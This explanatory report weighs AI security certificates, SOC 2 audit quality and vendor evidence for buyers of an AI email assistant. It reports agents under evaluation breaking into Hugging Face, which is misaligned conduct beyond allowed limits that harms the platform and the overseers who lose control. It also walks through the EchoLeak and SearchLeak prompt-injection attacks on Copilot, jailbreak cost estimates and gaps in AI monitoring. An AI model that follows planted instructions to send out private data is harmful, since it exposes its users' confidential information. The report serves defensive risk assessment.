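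The AICPA and AIUC call the certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). HITRUST would presumably dispute the claim to be first. How comprehensive the review is will depend on the vendor's choices, because a SOC 2 report may cover only the security category, and an AIUC-1 certificate may cover only one agent. The review's independence is also open to question while AIUC both writes the standard and runs the tests.

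The pairing addresses one of Zeltser's criticisms, that AIUC-1 is a "standard" only on AIUC's own authority, while an established professional body governs SOC 2. The AICPA's support gives AIUC-1 more standing with companies that already rely on accountants' reports, but it does not make the attack tests harder to pass.

Customers will need to check that the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 parts cover the same system and period. If the SOC 2 part covers the vendor's main platform for 2026 and the AIUC-1 part covers an agent launched that November, the auditor may have examined the agent's access controls for only a few weeks, or not at all. Customers also need the date of the last attack test, which may be more recent than anything in the SOC 2 part.

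### What official bodies require

The European Union's AI Act is the only main official text that makes resistance to attack a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance, including through data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline*, by Synack, which sells security testing, interprets the Act as requiring proof that a system withstands real attack conditions. That goes further than the text, which requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and sets no success rate.

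Article 15 also covers fewer products than vendors' marketing may suggest. An assistant that answers email and updates customer records is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the same software could if a company used it to screen job applications. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own compliance, so "complies with Article 15" will often be the vendor's own declaration.

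The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A customer who plans to rely on Article 15 should confirm which date applies to its use of the system.

A harmonised standard is supposed to supply the details of Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring the same presumption, because it covers how a company is managed rather than the properties of a particular system, which Article 15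 regulates.

ETSI, another European standards body, has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It grew out of a British code of practice and covers systems from design to retirement. ETSI writes standards but does not certify companies against them, so a vendor that claims to follow EN 304 223 may have assessed itself. Customers should ask who did the assessment and what evidence it was based on.

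In the United States, NIST began work in 2025 on security overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. The planned uses include a single AI agent and several agents working together. NIST does not issue certificates for them. Zeltser notes that it also issues none for its AI risk management framework or its draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, which are both guidance. A government agency or a private customer can still write controls from the overlays into a contract and ask the email assistant's vendor to show how it meets each one.

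## How reliable are the auditors and their reports?

Most security auditors probably do honest work, but customers can seldom tell from a report how carefully its auditor worked. The vendor chooses the auditor, pays the fee, helps set the scope and decides who may read the report. In 2026, leaders of the accounting profession warned that some firms were signing near-identical SOC 2 reports for many companies, though they gave no figures on how often this happens.

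Suppose the email assistant's vendor gets quotes from two accounting firms. One would charge $60,000 and take three months, and the other would charge $10,000 and take two weeks. Many customers only check that a report exists, so the cheaper one will satisfy them. The vendor has a reason to pay more only if it wants to find its own weaknesses or expects a customer to read the report closely. A firm that finds many problems may also lose the client the next year. If the firm misses a problem, much of the harm falls on the vendor's customers, who did not hire the firm.

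Customers see only the auditor's report. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor may say that they inspected 25 software changes, but the report does not include the records of those changes or the auditor's notes, so the customer has to trust that the inspection took place.

### What happened with website trust seals

Research on an older kind of certificate shows how badly this arrangement can work. In the 2000s, websites paid a company called TRUSTe for a seal that vouched for how they treated visitors' personal information. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

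In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman examined more than 500,000 popular sites and found that 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. A visitor who saw the seal therefore had slightly more reason to worry than one who did not. The difference in rates remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Untrustworthy companies have a lot to gain from a certificate, and they get one if the checks are light. A certificate is evidence that a company is trustworthy only if trustworthy companies receive it more often than untrustworthy ones.

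Suppose 80 of 100 AI vendors are careful with security and 20 are careless, and 48 of the careful ones hold a certificate. The value of the certificate then depends on how many careless vendors also hold one:

| Careless vendors with a certificate | Share of certified vendors that are careful |
|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 94% |
| 12 of 20 | 80%, the same as among all vendors |
| 18 of 20 | 73% |

Customers almost never learn the number in the first column, but TRUSTe's record suggested that it was high. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and found that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led TRUSTe to require a member to change anything.

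TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sets of figures could be right, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still attract more than its share of bad ones. Edelman sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, whose tests did not check whether sites followed TRUSTe's rules. Those rules allowed a certified site to send its users hundreds of emails a week. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the seal was a poor guide to what visitors cared about than that TRUSTe broke its own rules.

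A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that it had a small positive value. Both certifiers took money from the companies they certified, so payment alone does not make a certificate worthless.

*Clubbing Seals*, a 2014 study by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, examined ten companies that scanned websites for weaknesses and sold security seals to those that passed, for between $84 and $2,388 a year. The researchers built an online shop with known flaws, and the best scanner found fewer than half of them. They also compared 2,238 sealed sites with unsealed sites of similar type and popularity, and found that the sealed sites took no more security precautions. With the owners' permission, they attacked nine sealed sites and found serious weaknesses in most, each within a working day.

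When a site failed a scan and did not fix the problem, most of the ten companies made the seal invisible. Visitors saw no warning, but an attacker who watched for disappearing seals could learn which sites had a known weakness. Similarly, an AI vendor does not have to show anyone a poor audit report or test result.

These findings apply only partly to SOC 2. TRUSTe relied heavily on companies' statements about themselves, and the security seals relied on automated scans. A SOC 2 report requires a licensed accountant, and a customer's security team can read what the accountant tested. Websites also chose whether to buy a seal, whereas many business customers demand a SOC 2 report from every vendor, so having one does not suggest that a vendor has something to hide. But vendors still choose their own auditors, and the vendors with the weakest controls have the most to gain from choosing the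 least demanding one. Edelman's figures cannot show whether vendors with weak controls do this with SOC 2.

### "Fast and easy" SOC 2 reports

Dozens of software companies now sell compliance platforms, which help vendors prepare for audits. A vendor connects its systems to the platform, which collects the evidence automatically, so the vendor doesn't have to send the auditor dozens of screenshots. Auditors generally welcome this, but they complain about platforms that also advertise the audit as quick and painless.

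*Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, warns about platforms that promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign a SOC 2 report, so some refer clients to networks of accountants, which are often small firms and sometimes have overseas operations. Their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year. If a firm with ten examiners signed 1,000 reports a year, each report would get about 18 hours of work.

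Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, says that any five reports from such a firm are the same except for the client's logo. Hurried auditors may also rely too much on asking questions. If an auditor only asks whether the email assistant's vendor closes former employees' accounts, and never checks the account list, the auditor will miss any account that everyone has forgotten.

Referrals can also weaken an auditor's independence. An accounting firm with 200 clients can withstand losing one that dislikes its findings. But if a single platform referred 150 of those clients, upsetting that platform could threaten most of the firm's business. In the Journal of Accountancy podcast *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki warned accountants about contracts that let a platform limit an audit's scope, timing or evidence,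 or what the auditor may report. She said the worst problem is platforms that allegedly promise a clean opinion and write the report themselves, which an accountant then signs without examining anything.

Pawlicki also said that most companies hire credible firms for their SOC 2 reports. The accountants who raised concerns have an interest in the matter, since their firms compete with the cheap ones and the AICPA represents the profession. The platforms reply that they make SOC 2 more efficient and open it to more companies. A fast audit can be legitimate, since examining a vendor with twenty employees and one product takes much less time than examining a bank. But an auditor can honestly produce a Type 2 report in two weeks only if the vendor had already been running its controls and keeping records for the months the report covers.

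In May 2026, the AICPA told its peer reviewers, accountants who examine a sample of another firm's past work, how to look for substandard SOC 2 audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonable, for example, the reviewers should take several reports, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work is "nonconforming", meaning it does not meet professional standards, and the firm may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its finished audits.

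A template report can look good on its own, and the fault may appear only when someone compares several. A customer with one report, or a reviewer with one file, may therefore miss it. A large company that buys from hundreds of vendors has a better chance of noticing, because it may already hold several reports from the same auditor.

From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, contact the lead reviewers early, and help them choose which audits to examine. Specialists also check some of the reviewers' conclusions under a programme that began in the mid-2010s. The AICPA says the programme has improved the work of both firms and reviewers, but its article includes no figures.

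### Delve and LiteLLM

One dispute about quick reports concerns Delve, a compliance platform founded in 2023 that investors valued at $300 million. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client accused it of fraud. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, the writer alleged that Delve produced identical audit reports, invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and used firms in India that approved reports without proper checks. Neither Sherry's article nor The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) establishes whether the allegations are true, and Sherry mentions speculation that the writer has ties to a competitor.

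Delve denies the allegations. On 20 March it replied that reports overlap because many clients adopt the same standard controls, and that its templates are only starting points. It said clients could choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms, which other platforms also use. On 3 April its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context.

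Delve's explanation could account for some of the similarity, since two companies on the same platform might well describe a login control in the same words. It would not explain identical risk assessments or sample sizes, because companies differ in their staff, systems and number of software changes. The anonymous writer published extracts in which every report allegedly used the same language about how well one control worked.

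Several consequences are undisputed. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". Wispr Flow, an AI company that had used Delve, carried out an internal audit, found gaps between its policies and its practice, and hired a rival platform. Such gaps can exist under any auditor, so they do not prove fraud. Bland, which builds AI agents for phone calls, said it was hiring an independent auditor to check its controls. The AICPA announced in *System and Organization Controls* that it was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promised action against any members who had broken professional standards and offered to help state regulators deal with unlicensed auditors.

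Six days after the first post, attackers compromised one of Delve's clients, the developer of LiteLLM, which is open-source software that connects applications to many AI models. LiteLLM's website displayed SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 credentials, and TechNadu's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* reports that Delve was responsible for both. On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a breach through LiteLLM that may have exposed sensitive company and user data, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

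The known cause of the attack does not support blaming the audit, despite the timing. PyPI (2026) traced the attack to a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner, which exposed a token that let the attackers publish malicious versions. These stole passwords and other secrets from computers that installed them. Another project, telnyx, was compromised in the same kind of attack. Both projects have since adopted a PyPI feature that removes the need for a long-lived publishing token. A careful auditor might have recommended this, but SOC 2 does not require it. The incident shows that a company with both credentials can still pass malware to its users, whether or not the audits were sound.

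### Who may audit an AI developer?

Only a licensed accountant may sign a SOC 2 report, but nobody licenses the people who test AI models. This matters more now that leading developers have promised outside checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

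1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

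In an article for Fortune, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, objected to the third layer because the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A developer could keep the promise by giving a team of experts full access for six months, or by hiring the firm that designed its controls to examine a few of them for a week.

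Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, clear methods, disclosure of business ties before the work begins, and independent reviews of assessors' work. Assessors would also need enough evidence and the freedom to report bad news. Schellman sells AI assurance, and rules like these would probably favour established audit firms over small research groups. But Desai concedes that audit experience does not qualify a firm to judge every part of an AI system, and that costly assessments could shut out smaller developers. The accord's missing definitions are a problem regardless of Schellman's commercial interest.

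Desai cites the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC as a sign of progress. Schellman audits for AIUC-1, so it stands to gain from the offering too. One of Desai's own questions, whether an assessor helped to build what it assesses, also applies to the offering, because AIUC helps vendors fill gaps in their safeguards before it tests their agents.

A testing firm can be independent of a vendor in one way and not in another. It might have no other business with the vendor but need the vendor's permission to publish, or it might be free to publish but hope to sell the vendor a filter for the weaknesses it finds. A customer cannot tell which of these applies from the word "independent" in a vendor's summary.

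Governments have started to look at the market for such work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that this contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035, growing about 30% a year, if barriers to AI adoption fell. Firms that assess other companies' systems were only a small part of the market. If demand grows that fast, the market will need many new assessors and could come under the same pressure for quick, cheap work as SOC 2 auditing. The department's roadmap explores ways to support high quality, but it dates from September 2025, under the previous prime minister. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes provisions on independent verification, but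 it is not law.

### What restrains auditors, and how well it works

Auditors have more to lose than the sellers of website seals did. Pawlicki explains that under US state law only licensed accountants may perform SOC 2 examinations, and they must provide the same level of assurance as in an audit of financial statements. Anyone who signs a report without a licence, or without enrolling in peer review, breaks that law. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, says an accountant who endorses a platform's false claims can also be liable for them.

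For ISO certificates, the main restraint is accreditation, which also bars a certification body from advising a company on the management system it certifies.

These rules most affect large firms, which could lose a valuable reputation over one bad report. A small firm that gets most of its income from one platform and does not expect anyone to compare its reports has less reason to follow them. Reviewers also look only at samples, so a firm may sign hundreds of poor reports before anyone notices.

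There is little direct evidence of how well the rules work for SOC 2. Financial auditing is a rough comparison, because the same profession does it under licensing, liability and closer official supervision. In 2025, Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* reported that a US Senate committee had accused KPMG of "willful blindness" in issuing clean audit reports for Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks that later failed. In a lawsuit, a former EY partner alleged that EY had not closed gaps exposed in 2020 by scandals such as the $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard.

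Those cases show that strict rules do not prevent every serious failure, but the cases are a poor guide to how often audits fail. The news seldom covers mistakes that companies correct after an audit or frauds that people abandon for fear of the auditor. A second auditor could produce better evidence by repeating the tests behind a random sample of SOC 2 reports and counting how often the first auditor's results were wrong.

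The AICPA is also considering a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating accounting firms a quality badge. The badge might help customers choose whose reports to trust, but by Edelman's condition it would be informative only if careless firms were less likely to get it than careful ones.

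## What have outside tests and real incidents shown that vendors' evidence did not?

Outside tests have shown large differences between vendors that the vendors' own documents leave out. Researchers have also found serious flaws in finished products from a company with many certificates. Most certificates never covered such flaws, so the flaws do not prove that the certificates are useless. There is little evidence on whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches than others.

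### Four models under the same attacks

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for each of four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations were possible, so they tested 1,000 random ones and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

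The researchers used the attacks to try to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they tested in three rounds. A combination first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. If it passed the last round, they counted it as a universal jailbreak for that model and area.

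| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

A customer could not have worked this out from the companies' own documents. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), points out that developers usually compare a model with their own previous one, which shows whether it has improved but not whether it is secure. For example, the expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, so Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, could have truthfully reported an improvement. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok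 4.3.

The dollar figures are rougher than they look. Each is the price of one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts needed to check a combination and the number of combinations an attacker would try. The $14,000 is a statistical minimum for two models on which the researchers found no jailbreak. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, about 3 in 1,000 of all combinations could still work, and the researchers used roughly that rate to estimate the cost of a search. A larger test with no successes would have produced a higher minimum for the same two models.

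The estimated cost of breaking the weaker models also depends on the method. The announcement puts the cost of a cyberattack jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24. The technical report gives $206 if the attacker tries each combination on a few requests before testing it fully, and $954 if the attacker skips that step. But Grok 4.5 was still the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second cheapest at every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is much firmer evidence than the prices.

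The announcement also claims more than the technical report when it says that a $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area. In the technical report, a universal jailbreak has to work in only one area, and none of the four models had one in biology. Customers should therefore read an outside tester's summary as carefully as a vendor's.

Even the clean result in biology is weak evidence. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 human labels and found that it missed 33% of the successful biology attacks. If it missed that many in the main test, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count. The judge may have done better than that, because the estimate rests on only 60 successful attacks and strong jailbreaks may be easier to recognise. Across all areas, it missed 24% of successes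 and wrongly counted 2% of failures as successes, so the hundreds of jailbreaks it found for Grok and Gemini are unlikely to be false alarms.

The test also left out the most dangerous attackers, those who adapt their attacks, because it used only attacks written in advance. The models had no tools to misuse, and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were accurate enough to help someone build a weapon. However, they ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning level, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak.

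FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version before publication so they could correct errors and improve their defences. Neither the technical report nor the announcement includes a reply from any of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer flagship models, so the July ranking is now mainly useful for showing how much vendors can differ.

Even a current ranking would cover only part of what the buyer of the email assistant needs to know, because it concerns users who ask for dangerous information. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations in FAR.AI's test, yet in a comparison Anthropic published the same month, indirect prompt injection succeeded against it 20% of the time within 15 attempts.

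### What the public version leaves out

In August 2026, Anthropic completed a risk report, its own assessment of how likely its models were to cause catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the internal version, which includes material that Anthropic withheld from the public.

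METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards. Some of the examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring did not cover all the work its models did as agents, and that there were simple ways to switch it off. Anthropic omitted the details to keep them out of search results and the data used to train future models. The precaution is sensible, but readers cannot tell whether the problems are minor or serious.

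Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because it relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after hearing its comments. The review is therefore good evidence that the internal and public versions gave different impressions, but the reviewers did not inspect the monitoring itself.

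Another METR project shows how much a company can withhold even from an outside report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where they might have disagreed.

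Anthropic also used its own model to check the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and began with a note that the model had a conflict of interest. Such a check may catch mistakes quickly, but it gives a customer little independent assurance because Anthropic chose the reviewer, the question and the documents.

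The contractor chats in that headline are an example of a gap Anthropic itself disclosed. Expert testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking its filters for blocking weapons questions without fully defeating them, but the filters could not protect conversations that did not pass through them.

A customer who sees only public documents should therefore treat a vendor's description of its safeguards as closer to the best case than to the average. METR's finding concerns how Anthropic monitors its own models, so it is only indirect evidence about the filters in a product that someone else builds on Claude. Anthropic also let outsiders read its internal report, and a vendor that has never done so may have larger gaps that no outsider has seen.

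### EchoLeak: one email and no click

In January 2025, the security research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential data. Copilot is very similar to the email assistant in this report's example. It answers employees' questions by searching the email and files they can open and passing the relevant text to a language model.

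The flaw, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, worked in four steps:

1. An attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and its search picked up the email along with the company's own material.
3. The model followed the instructions and put confidential information into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's software contacted that address automatically, which delivered the information to the attacker.

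The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Copilot had several defences, including a classifier that looked for planted instructions and a filter that removed suspicious links. Each defence might have passed a test of its own, but the attack got past them one after another, as Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the repair in May 2025 and that Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The flaw therefore stayed open for about four months after Microsoft learned of it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a score of 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything.

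Customers had little way to check either statement. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and fixed the flaw there. The flaw's public entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, names the product but has only a dash in the field for the affected version. A company that runs software on its own computers can look up which version it was running and for how long.

None of the standards Microsoft was assessed against at the time required anyone to test Copilot with a hostile email. Microsoft had SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for Microsoft 365, which includes Copilot. In March 2025, while the flaw was still open, it announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Copilot itself.

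An auditor who tested Copilot's permissions would probably have found them in order, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. The problem was that Copilot mixed a stranger's text with that material. The researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, said an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could have asked how Microsoft assessed the risk of planted instructions, and Microsoft could have described the classifier in response.

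A test of the model alone would have missed most of the problem as well, since the leak also depended on the link filter and on how the software displayed answers. An expert attack on the complete product had the best chance of finding it. AIUC-1 now requires attacks on the certified agent, but the company behind it launched publicly only in July 2025. Even its testers would have had to get past the same series of defences in the time available.

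The older certificates were more relevant to what happened next, because they cover how a company receives, ranks and repairs reported flaws. Microsoft did all of this, though a customer might still consider four months too long to repair a flaw that exposed its email. A vendor with no such procedure could have taken longer or ignored the report.

Willison writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that attacks similar to EchoLeak had already appeared in a dozen products. He warns about systems with what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way to send information out. A customer can check for all three without running an attack. The email assistant clearly has the first two, so the customer's most useful question is how information could leave, including through links and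 images in the assistant's answers.

### A similar flaw a year later

On 15 June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to Microsoft's own website that contained hidden instructions. If an employee clicked it, Copilot searched their mail, calendar and files, and information from the results could reach the attacker. That information could include security codes, which could have let the attacker into other accounts.

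The attack combined prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws. Microsoft had a protection that made dangerous output harmless, but it took effect only after Copilot had finished its answer, when the information had already left. A trusted Microsoft service passed the information on to an outside address. An audit confirming that the protection was switched on would not have revealed the flaw.

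Varonis had earlier used the same entry point to attack Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and was surprised that it also worked on the business version. A customer who reads that a vendor has fixed a flaw in one product may therefore want to ask whether the vendor checked its other products for the same flaw.

The severity ratings for this flaw differ. Microsoft called it critical, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. A company that investigates only flaws scoring 9 or more would have looked into EchoLeak and skipped this one, although both exposed much the same data.

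Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and Varonis does not report that any attacker used it. Varonis sells data security products, so it benefits from publicity about such flaws, but Microsoft confirmed this one by listing it as CVE-2026-42824.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part. No outsider had tricked them into it, so the incident was a failure to contain the agents. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection are not designed to predict such failures.

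### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

It is tempting to conclude from EchoLeak that Microsoft's certificates were worthless. But a flaw at one certified company shows only that certified companies can have flaws. To judge the certificates, someone would have to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones. Suppose a survey of 1,000 AI vendors found the following:

| | Certified | Not certified |
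|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 600 | 400 |
| Vendors with a breach in the past year | 12 | 12 |
| Breach rate | 2% | 3% |

Certified vendors had a third fewer breaches per vendor than uncertified ones, even though they made up half of the vendors that were breached.

The absence of certified companies from a list of major breaches is weak evidence that certification prevents them. PECB, a certification body, has claimed that none of the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015 happened at a company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. But only about 24,000 companies in the world had one at the end of 2014. If 5% of the companies large enough to suffer such a breach were certified, and the certificate made no difference, a list of 20 breaches would still include no certified company 36% of the time.

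Comparing breach rates for certified and uncertified companies would still not show how well certification prevents breaches. As with HITRUST's breach figure, certified companies may have been more careful to begin with. Large companies with valuable data may be more likely to have a certificate, and they attract more attackers, which would make certificates look less effective than they are. Certified companies may also detect and report more of their breaches because they keep better records.

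Simple comparisons can also mislead because companies often improve their security after a breach, which could make good security look like a cause of breaches. Economists studying Israeli companies tried to avoid this problem by using the companies' answers about a cybersecurity directive, which had led some of them to adopt more protections for reasons other than a recent attack. They found that adopting more security controls reduced the chance of a breach. This is encouraging evidence for certificates, which are supposed to make companies adopt such controls, but the study measured only the controls.

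*The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard*, by Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues, reviews 15 years of research on the standard, but studies of its effects often measure something other than breaches. Mirtsch et al. (2021) asked 125 companies what effects they had experienced from the standard. Companies that have paid for a certificate may overestimate its benefits, and they cannot know how many attacks they would have suffered without it. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of new certificates and found that share prices rose more than expected. Investors may have expected better security, or just more sales to customers who require a certificate.

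A direct study of AI vendors would be difficult because breaches are rare. Researchers would need about 3,800 vendors in each group to detect a real difference between breach rates of 2% and 3% a year with reasonable confidence. In the invented survey of 1,000 vendors, the difference could easily be due to chance. Breach counts would also leave out EchoLeak and SearchLeak, since no one is known to have lost data to either.

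Researchers could learn more by attacking the products, as FAR.AI did with models. They might take 20 email assistants with an AIUC-1 certificate and 20 without, all with similar tools and permissions, and send the same planted instructions to all 40. Within days they would have an attack success rate for each product, whether or not a real attacker had ever tried to break it. Similarly, Edelman could show that TRUSTe's seal was a poor guide because SiteAdvisor had tested websites both with and without it.

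## How can a customer weigh the evidence in a particular purchase?

A customer can start with the harms it most wants to avoid and check what each of the vendor's documents shows about them. For the email assistant, the documents give fair assurance about the vendor's access controls but very little about what a hostile email can do. A few questions and a small test can supply some of the missing evidence, but limiting what the assistant can do is the most reliable way to reduce the risk.

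Suppose the customer is a wholesaler with 150 staff and 40,000 customer records, and the vendor built its assistant on another company's model. The vendor's SOC 2 report covers only the security category, for the year to June 2026, and excludes the model provider. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the development of its AI products. The vendor also sends the model's system card and a two-page red-team summary. The summary lists two serious findings, both fixed, in a version of the assistant that had no mailbox access.

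### Four harms and four documents

| Harm | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | System card | Red-team summary | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes the assistant send out private data | The vendor restricts and logs access to its systems | The vendor has a process for assessing the risk | How often the model follows planted instructions in the provider's tests | Almost nothing, since the tested version had no mailbox | How often such an attack works on the finished product |
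| An employee extracts records they may not see | Access controls worked in the cases the auditor sampled | Someone is responsible for the risk of misuse | How well the model resists jailbreaks | Whether testers got the assistant to break its rules | Whether the software checks the employee's permissions or only the assistant's |
| One customer's data reaches another | The vendor separates customers' storage, if it lists this as a control | The vendor has rules for using customers' data | Nothing about the vendor's storage | Nothing, if the testers had only one account | Whether searches and shared models also keep customers apart |
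| A model update weakens protection | Someone approves changes to the product | The vendor has a procedure for adopting new models | Results for one version of the model | Results for one version of the product | Whether anyone repeats the attack tests after an update |

The gap is widest for the planted email, because the system card covers the model and not the finished product. The wholesaler needs test results for the assistant when it is connected to a mailbox. If the vendor has none, the wholesaler would learn how the product handles hostile mail only by using it.

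For restricted records, the design of the software matters more than the jailbreak rate. Suppose a sales trainee who may not open credit files asks the assistant for one. In a safe design, the database checks the trainee's permissions and refuses, however the request is worded. In a riskier design, the assistant can open every file and has only an instruction about what to withhold, which a jailbreak might overcome. The wholesaler should ask whose permissions the database checks, and can confirm the answer in a few minutes with a trainee's account.

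The SOC 2 report is most useful for the third harm, because an auditor can inspect how the vendor stores different customers' data. The wholesaler should still ask whether customers share a search index, temporary storage or a trained model, and how the vendor tests whether their data stays separate.

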